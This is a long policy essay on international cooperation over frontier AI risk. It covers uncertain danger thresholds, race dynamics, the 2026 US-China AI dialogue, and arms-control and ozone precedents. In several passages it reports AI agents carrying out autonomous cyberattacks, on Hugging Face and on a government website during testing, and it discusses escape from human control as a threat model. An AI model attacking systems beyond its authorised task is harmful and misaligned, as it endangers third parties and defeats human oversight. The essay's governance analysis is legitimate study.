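Nobody has found AI's equivalent of the 150-chip threshold, which would be the level of ability at which a model could, for example, escape human control or help an amateur kill millions of people. Researchers and campaigners have proposed thresholds, usually based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found suggestions that oversight should begin at 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. In the laboratory, cooperation failed when the threshold could be 7 percent above or below its expected value.

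The comparison is a little unfair, because these figures mainly serve to select models for closer inspection, and their proposers did not claim to know where disaster begins. But a government that has to stop at 10<sup>24</sup> operations will ask what happens at that point, and the answer is probably nothing. Developers have since trained models well above all four levels without causing a catastrophe, which makes it harder to persuade anyone that disaster begins at the next proposed limit.

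The computation thresholds also have to be updated, because developers need less computation to reach the same ability as methods improve. Some researchers want to revise the figures every couple of months. Climate negotiators had a similar problem. They settled on a limit of 2°C of warming in 2009 and were discussing 1.5°C a year later, although scientists had not established that disaster would begin at either. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted to base the limit on science because one chosen by politicians would not be credible.

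An arbitrary line can still hold if those who might cross it fear punishment by other governments. Those governments need to be able to detect a crossing and agree in advance on how to respond. Lines about conduct are better for this than lines about computation. For example, the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 said that no AI system should carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI's agents arguably crossed that line when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But scientists had only recommended the line, and governments had not agreed on any response.

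Companies use their own capability thresholds to decide when to act, but those thresholds don't show a rival government where the danger begins.

Better tests could narrow the uncertainty. Anthropic had found that quick biology tests could not prove a model dangerous. Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests first deciding what evidence would convince policymakers, then designing a test to look for it. A randomised trial could check whether a model helps untrained people get closer to making a bioweapon, which might reveal a fairly clear danger point for biological misuse. Such a trial would be much harder to design for loss of control, because an actual loss of control might be impossible to stop.

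### From humanity's survival to the nation's

So far the example has assumed that all the states fear the same thing. But an official who securitises AI, presenting it as a threat to survival, also has to say whose survival is at stake. The obvious remedy for a threat to humanity is for everyone to hold back, while the remedy for a threat to the nation may be to build the technology first. Securitisation theory treats security as a status that people give to an issue, not as an objective condition. The theory helps explain how AI became a matter of high politics but, as *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* points out, it explains little about how different systems of government then act on the threat.

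Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states repeatedly fail to protect humankind from threats to its existence. *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial page, reproduces the abstract. Sears found that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete, since no world authority can act for humanity. Each of them hears two accounts of the danger, one about humanity's security and one about the nation's. Three things affect which account wins:

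- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- the power and interests of the people at home who raise the alarm
- what leaders believe about the threat

When these favour the national account, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. AI was one of Sears's three main cases, and events since his death fit the argument quite well, including Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China. Warnings meant to raise fear of the shared danger may also raise fear of the rival, because an AI system powerful enough to threaten everyone would also be valuable in a war.

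In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry doubt that the two accounts are so easy to separate. They argue that the language of security developed around nation states and still divides the world into "us" and "them". Whoever speaks for humanity also has to decide what humanity needs, and powerful states may present their own interests as everyone's. This concern helps explain why a country like India might distrust a safety rule written in Washington or London, even if the danger is real.

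Sears may also oppose humanity and nation too sharply. In the condition above, C is the state's own loss, so even a purely selfish government could keep its promise. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that protection for humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national security. On this view, diplomats should try to show a general that the country would be among the victims, rather than try to persuade the general to care more about humankind than about the country.

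A national framing does not have to end in a race either. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht objects to commentators who treat AI's move into national security as inevitable. He discusses *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to prevent destabilising AI through something like the nuclear stand-off of the cold war. Restraint based on fear of other states might work, but rivals would also need to know which projects were dangerous enough to justify a response, so the unknown danger point would be a problem here too.

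### The Baruch Plan

At the Security Council in September 2026, the French foreign minister compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. Governments tried to control atomic energy then and failed, even though its danger was much more vivid than AI's is now.

American officials first proposed an international Atomic Development Authority in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* explains that the authority would have been the sole owner of nuclear technology and would have promoted its peaceful use, and that the officials did not propose to outlaw nuclear weapons. On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American representative Bernard Baruch presented the UN Atomic Energy Commission with a plan based largely on the report.

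Baruch used the catastrophe framing bluntly in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Yet he also said that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb", because fear of a weapon had never stopped people from using it.

The commission adopted its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a newspaper article from the time, republished in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, argued that the plan's removal of the great powers' veto violated the UN Charter. The Soviet Union also complained that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States refused to give up its weapons before adequate controls were in place, and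 kept building more. The plan had failed by early 1947.

Sears argues that the national account prevailed over the human one. The dispute supports him, since each side worried about what the other could do to it under the plan. But the human account may never have received much consideration in Moscow. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that, according to Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or desirable. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal paper that builds on Sears's work, adds that even President Truman was only half persuaded by calls for international control. Better evidence of the shared danger might have helped if leaders were not convinced of it, but it would have made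 little difference if they were convinced and feared their rival more.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a third explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, which seems to mean treating them as permanent conditions to live with. They found this in the atomic debates of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

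The Baruch Plan shows how hard it is to reach an agreement, but it never took effect, so the Biological Weapons Convention is a better test of whether an agreement lasts. Sears counted the convention among the cases in which the great powers treated a threat as shared. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questions whether it was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. Fear of biological weapons got Moscow to sign the convention but not to comply with it. Belfield suggests limits on missile defence as a better example of cooperation between great powers. They lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

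### What could make fear work better

The ten-state example is too pessimistic in one respect, because very few countries can build frontier AI. Suppose only two states matter, with the same losses as before, and nobody knows whether preventing disaster takes restraint from one of them or both. Each state that holds back then cuts the risk by half, which is worth 10 to it, and gives up 4. Both therefore hold back despite not knowing the danger point. Fear could thus hold together an agreement between the United States and China more easily than one among ten equal powers, at least while neither country sees much value in getting ahead.

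Supporters of the catastrophe framing can also say that 20 is far too small a number for the end of the world, and that if C is large enough, even a tiny p is sufficient. The arithmetic is correct, but people don't seem to weigh remote disasters this way. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed far off, and they felt they could do nothing about it. A politician with a few years left in office has similar reasons to wait.

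The same article quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of halting advanced AI, who compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. The next rung always looks like a reasonable gamble, especially to someone who cares little about the distant future.

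Incidents might show how close a dangerous threshold is, and one of the 2026 break-ins helped persuade OpenAI to slow its work. If further incidents showed that a particular ability reliably leads to a loss of containment, governments could agree on a limit just below it. Hurlstone and colleagues offer some support for this, since their narrow warning led people to contribute more halfway through the game.

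But an incident has to be very informative to have that effect, and the broad warning in the same experiment achieved little. The attack on Hugging Face did not show how capable a model would have to become before people could no longer stop the model, and the attack's quick end may even have reassured some officials. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a tipping point can be false alarms, fail to appear, or come too late for anyone to do much.

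There may also be no single point to find, because keeping AI under control could be a long, untidy effort in which each careless decision adds a little risk. Governments would then stay in something like the example's uncertain case, however much they learned.

Waiting for a clearer danger can make a technology harder to restrict. The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that uncertainty at first prevents strong agreements on new technologies, and that while this difficulty eases with time, societies come to depend on the technology. For example, there was no consensus on the danger of nuclear weapons when scientists invented them, and by the time there was, armies and alliances relied on them. If AI follows the same course, governments may learn where the danger point is only after their hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on the systems that are approaching it.

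Negotiators can make some progress before then. Hurlstone and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which groups knew the final threshold. In one, an interim target halfway through the game modestly improved their chances of reaching the threshold. In the other, the software made three players in each group pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Groups tended to stay in this unfair pattern, but they avoided disaster much more often when players could announce what they intended to give. The players who had paid nothing pledged to make up the difference, and the others believed them. In AI, the countries with the leading developers are the ones that could make such an offer, for example by accepting inspections of their own companies before they ask anyone else to hold back.

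## Whether rivalry rules out restraint

Fear of disaster could in principle lead two powers to cooperate more easily than ten, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading AI developers. But the two countries are rivals. Some hold that officials who call AI a race help to make it one, because a government that thinks it is racing expects the other side to cheat and so drops its own safety promises when they get in the way. Others reply that the rivalry is real whatever it is called, because AI affects wealth and military power, and that rivals can still agree when both would lose without an agreement.

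If talk of a race is what makes restraint difficult, changing the vocabulary would be an easy way to improve safety. Otherwise, diplomats can let politicians talk as they like and work on terms that a suspicious government could accept.

### How big a lead breaks a promise

So far the ten-state example has treated a lead as worthless. Suppose again that all the states know eight must hold back, and exactly eight do. A state that defects saves its burden of 4 and gains a lead, but it also brings on a disaster in which it loses 20, so it defects if the lead is worth more than 16. If it thinks the disaster has only a 50 percent chance of happening, it expects to lose 10, and a lead worth more than 6 is enough.

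These figures assume that the defector keeps its lead even if the disaster happens. That could be true of a limited disaster, but is unlikely if people lose control of the AI that gave the country its lead. If the disaster would destroy the lead, no lead justifies defecting when disaster is certain. When the chance of disaster is 50%, the lead must be worth more than 12 to justify defecting, because the state has only an even chance of keeping it. Diplomats who fear catastrophe could do more to persuade competitive governments by explaining that they would lose their lead, as well as describing how bad the disaster would be.

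States may also care about doing better than their rivals, which scholars of international relations call a concern for relative gains. Such a government might refuse a deal that makes it richer if the deal enriches its rival even more, since the rival could spend the difference on weapons. Suppose a state in the example counts every 2 that the others lose on average as a gain of 1 for itself. It then counts a disaster in which everyone loses 20 as a loss of only 10. The state defects once its lead is worth more than 6, as if it thought the danger half likely.

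Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains matters most when there are only two states. With many states, one that refuses a good deal with a rival falls behind everyone else. This complicates restraint on AI, because having only two main powers makes fear more effective at encouraging restraint but also makes each power more sensitive to the other's gains.

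### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman include enmity in a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

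A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team whose AI turns out safe is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0 and finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

When two teams know each other's skill and the leader has an advantage of Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Such a win is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore takes the gamble whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader does not set s any higher than that. With an advantage of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 60 percent.

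Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Hostile language may increase enmity, which makes the race more dangerous. But a longer lead makes the race safer, which is the usual argument for export controls. The model assumes that one team wins everything at once. If rivals can catch up within months, as they have so far, a team gains less by racing recklessly.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, complete enmity, and skill drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when neither team knows its own or the other's skill. When both teams know both skill levels, it averages 67 percent, because teams that discover they are nearly level take the biggest risks. In the model, teams learn about skill but never see how careful their rivals are before choosing their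 own safety level. Inspectors could provide that information, so the finding doesn't mean that rivals should avoid inspecting each other.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages haste and discourages dialogue. An actual race would also tempt developers to neglect safety, and winning it could give one group too much power. They suggested presenting AI as a shared priority for the global good instead.

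Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which concluded that US-associated actors had largely constructed the story of a race to superintelligence. The paper found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing towards superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, though it doesn't deny that the United States and China compete in AI. Its judgement covers Chinese intentions up to early 2025, and these may have changed since.

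During the cold war, a false story about an arms race had real effects. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, American officials knew from satellite photographs that the United States was well ahead, yet the Kennedy administration still built a much larger missile force, and the Soviet Union spent years catching up. However, the rivalry was real, and both countries would probably have built many missiles without the slogan.

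Laboratory experiments show more precisely how a label can affect behaviour. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. The payoffs were always the same, but about a third of players cooperated when the experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game", and about two thirds when they called it the "Community Game".

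Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in *Social framing effects* (2012), but it vanished when the second player could see the first player's move before choosing. They concluded that a label mainly changes what people expect others to do, not how much they want to cooperate. If governments behave the same way, hostile language does the most harm when neither side can see what the other is doing. Better monitoring would then make the language matter less.

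Surveys suggest that ordinary people are harder to persuade. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported an experiment from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some participants read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, some a warning about the risks of an arms race, and some an appeal to common humanity. They then judged whether the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

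Only one of the messages had much effect. People who read about the risks of an arms race agreed 27 percent less with investing more in military AI, but were not significantly more supportive of cooperation. Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many people evidently saw no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating with it.

In *The Impact of In-Group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim varied which countries would gain or lose from a trade policy. Some Americans who saw countries as competitors preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner over one that helped both. These voters might find a safety agreement harder to support if China visibly liked it.

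None of these experiments tested officials, and the two surveys covered only Americans. These results give some support to the worry about race language, but not enough to expect that different language would produce an agreement between two governments that can't check on each other.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

Governments' actions are a better test of whether rivalry rules out restraint. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but his administration agreed with China in September 2026 to set up a dialogue and an incident channel.

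Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold government talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement on gov.cn. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes the planned meeting as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. Officials instead discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

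Each government published its own account of the result. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Yonhap quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

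| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

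The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry did not mention this. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so officials are unlikely to read "SI incident" in the narrower sense that researchers usually give "superintelligence", which is AI far more capable than people. Under that definition, an official could argue that no "SI incident" has happened yet.

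The missing definition of an incident matters more. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. American and Chinese officials could use the same name for the technology and still disagree about whether they had to report a model that broke into a foreign bank during a test.

The two governments' earlier talks show that they can agree on a term without agreeing on its meaning. After the Beijing summit in May, both spoke of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their statements in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that Washington meant a package of practical deals, while Beijing meant a doctrine for the relationship. In September, the two governments' texts described almost the same arrangement in different words.

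Race language did affect how some people in China understood Washington's offer of AI talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the race. A government that proposes safety talks during a race can look weak, which may discourage it from asking. But others in China had already described a common danger. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (aisafetychina) cites former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Shortly before the May summit, the official *People's Daily* also called AI safety a shared challenge for the two countries.

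### What the November round produced

In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would have been a modest but useful result, because each government could have learned how its rival tests models without either side handing over its models.

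Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" but that the two had not discussed the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, announcing that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

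Bessent described this agreement differently within one interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans had to be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later said this applied only to a "major military operation". An AI system that chose targets for a single drone on its own would break the first version but probably not the second.

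The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a military agreement, the incident channel or any separate session of the dialogue. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", while Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

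On the public evidence, the November round produced a conversation between the two leaders and a military understanding that only the American side has described. Officials may have exchanged testing methods in private. Both governments can say they kept their promise to talk in November, but an outsider can't tell whether the channel exists yet. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

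Competition continued throughout. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Experts disagree about whether this combination can last. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical safety dialogue "harder, not easier". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to consider loosening chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep chips out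 of the talks and limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices.

MacCarthy and Schonander's plan is the easiest to start because neither side has to give up anything it values, but for the same reason it would probably commit them to little. Mallaby's plan could commit them to more, since China would get something for its restraint and have something to lose by cheating. But chips are hard to take back once sold, so Washington would want strong proof of compliance before selling them.

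An earlier round of talks suggests that talk of a race was not the main obstacle to agreement. The Biden administration, which spoke much more readily about catastrophic risk than the Trump administration, met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the meeting had a positive tone but produced no joint statement, specific project or new rules. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both administrations restricted chip sales to China while they talked, and neither got detailed commitments on testing or releasing AI models. The rivalry itself and the difficulty of verifying commitments explain this better than the language each administration used.

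### The hotline and SALT

Supporters of talks often cite the cold war. China Daily quotes a commentator, Teng, who argues that Washington and Moscow reduced nuclear risks together while competing fiercely, and that cooperation on AI "is not a concession". In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman describes an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security as based on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

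The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline of 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to arrive. In June the two governments signed a short memorandum that specified teleprinters at each end, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link. Each side promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line opened in August, and operators tested it every hour.

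After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. A similar message could help in an AI incident. Tsinghua CISS warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American model broke into a Chinese ministry's computer systems during a test, as an OpenAI agent reportedly did with an Australian government website, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it.

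The 1963 memorandum settled how messages would travel and who would deliver them, without requiring a common view of the cold war. A 1971 agreement settled what to report, including any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. The published texts on the AI channel have none of this detail, and governments could add it without ending their technological competition.

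Rivals find it harder to limit what they build than to set up a hotline to explain themselves. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side could use its satellites to check that the other was complying, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide evidence from them.

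The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which were large enough for satellites to count, but not the warheads inside the missiles. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew while they kept to the limit. A limit on AI chips could have a similar result if companies obeyed it but put more effort into better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

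Concern for relative gains also caused trouble almost immediately. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States had more warheads and bombers, so the deal was less uneven than it looked, but Congress still asked that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. An AI agreement would face the same objection if one country had more chips and the other had cheaper models, because people would argue about which advantage to count.

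### Why checking matters more than agreeing on words

The Soviet Union accepted clear terms in both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and cheated on both. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the missile treaty. Washington complained for years, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The biological convention had no inspectors, and laboratories are much easier to hide than a radar, so the Soviet weapons programme continued for nearly two decades before defectors revealed its scale.

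The experiments support the same conclusion. Shared language may persuade a government that its rival probably means well, but a rival who plans to cheat can use the same language, as a prudent defence ministry knows. Evidence that the rival has complied is useful even to people who think the rival is lying.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), however, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state's security, and that often no arrangement does both. An inspector who checks whether an AI company tested a model properly might also learn how the company built it. For a government worried about relative gains, that could be worse than having no agreement.

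Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs while revealing less in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The specialised chips that train a large model would occasionally save a record of its weights. The developer would later describe the training run to an inspector, who could repeat small parts of it and check that the results matched the saved records. Other inspectors would track the chips, so that nobody could train a forbidden model on hidden ones. These checks might show whether a company had kept to an agreed limit on training, but not whether the finished model was safe.

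American export controls complicate any scheme that depends on counting chips. The United States knows most about the chips its own companies design, which are the ones it is trying to keep from China. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was building its own supply. If that continues, the controls may slow China for a few years but leave the United States less able to count China's chips.

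The incident channel could begin with an easier step, sharing records of what a model did. After an accident, the country whose model caused it could hand over these records along with its explanation, as Delangue proposed at the Security Council, and the victim could compare them with the records on its own servers. Neither government would have to open a laboratory to the other, and each time a country was caught making a false report, its next one would be less believable.

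## Whether wider membership dilutes commitments or steadies them

An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out about 190 countries. Diplomats disagree about whether to include them. Some expect each additional government to raise an objection or push its own topic, until the text contains only what everyone already accepted. Others think a pact between a few governments is fragile, because a developer can move to a country outside it and it can end if one member changes its mind.

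### How extra members weaken a text

When a text needs everyone's consent, the least willing government decides how strong its commitments are. Extra topics also use up negotiating time and bring in old quarrels. Velasco and colleagues attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, partly to its clearly defined scope. They warn that subjects such as misinformation could draw the AI summits into disputes over social media.

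Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) similarly found, using a model, that a treaty with no outside enforcement could keep many members only when cooperation gained them little over acting separately.

The AI texts fit this account. The New Delhi Declaration imposes no binding duty, and 87 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. No government has broken it, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance may only show that a treaty required little. The governments behind the autumn 2026 calls asked for more, without the support of the United States or China. Still, there are too few texts to establish that the number of countries made the difference. The Seoul Declaration wasn't binding either, though only ten countries and the EU backed it, and the Trump administration would probably refuse binding limits from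 a group of any size.

The order in which countries join may matter as much as how many join. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group that starts with its keenest members and admits others gradually can reach deeper cooperation than one that admits everyone at once. The reluctant countries then have less influence over the original rules. The Call for Control has grown this way, from the 21 countries that Stanciuc counted on 22 September to the 32 that Global Issues reported on 20 November. But few of the newcomers probably had much to lose, since hardly any country has a frontier developer to restrain.

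Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off disappears if members can accept different levels of obligation. The Paris Call allows this. In the Dutch government's version, participants promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so Bahrain and France could hold companies to different rules. That makes the text easier to sign, but a government with weak standards can meet its promise without changing them.

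### What a small pact leaves open

Shipping shows how outsiders can undermine strict rules. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid tougher rules at home. In 1982 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign-registered ships that called at their ports. AI developers could look for lenient countries too. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, which is hard to move or hide, so a small group of governments might control training. Running a copied model takes far less equipment, so many more countries could host it.

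A small pact also depends heavily on each member. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when the United States left in 2002, because Russia couldn't continue a two-party treaty alone. The Paris climate agreement remains in force for nearly everyone else even though the United States has left it twice. But each member chooses its own emissions target, which makes it easier to stay. Wide membership has kept the agreement going, but it hasn't ensured that members cut emissions fast enough.

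### Paying a reluctant state to join

In the earlier example of ten states, eight must hold back to prevent a disaster in which every state would lose 20. Suppose two won't hold back on any terms, so the agreement needs all the others. Seven of those would lose 4 each by holding back, as before. The eighth would lose 22, perhaps because it is poor and was counting on AI for medical care and teaching that it can't otherwise afford. It refuses, knowing disaster will follow, because it would rather lose 20 than 22. The other seven then gain nothing by holding back, and every state loses 20.

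If the seven offer the reluctant state access or aid worth 3, its net loss from restraint falls to 19 and it joins. If they split the offer equally, each contributes about 0.43, much less than the 16 it gains from the agreement by giving up 4 instead of losing 20.

They could also threaten outsiders with a trade ban. If the ban made an outsider lose 3, the state would lose 23 by refusing instead of 20, so it would again join. But it would then lose 22, which is 2 more than if there were no agreement. With aid, it would lose 1 less than if there were no agreement. A state that joins only because of a threat has good reason to resent the agreement and to leave if the threat weakens.

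The price would be hard to settle in practice. The eighth state could hold out for far more than 3, since the other seven would pay up to 112 between them. Other states could pretend to be reluctant, and each donor would prefer the others to pay. If the donors paid all the aid at once, the eighth state would then face the original choice again, 20 against 22, so they should pay in instalments.

### Ozone: paying for a substitute

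Governments faced this problem over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which members would roughly halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got a ten-year grace period. China and India still stayed out, because both expected millions of families to buy their first fridge and CFCs were the cheap way to make one.

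In London in 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. They planned $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and neither group can outvote the other.

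Trade measures made it costly to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them, so each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer trading partners. To make these bans matter from the start, the negotiators specified that the treaty would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

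By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. As membership grew, the treaty expanded from eight chemicals to nearly a hundred and from partial cuts to complete phase-outs. So wider membership doesn't have to weaken a treaty if the members pay for it and penalise countries that stay out.

But ozone was an easier problem than AI. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could profit from selling the substitutes. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett points out that, by the American government's estimates, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone.

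Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that CFC-11 emissions had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret AI training run uses a lot of electricity but releases no comparable gas that other countries could measure.

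### Nuclear power: paying with the technology itself

The Multilateral Fund bought equipment that worked without CFCs, so its spending directly reduced the danger. The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more awkward. Most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members promised to share equipment, materials and knowledge. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

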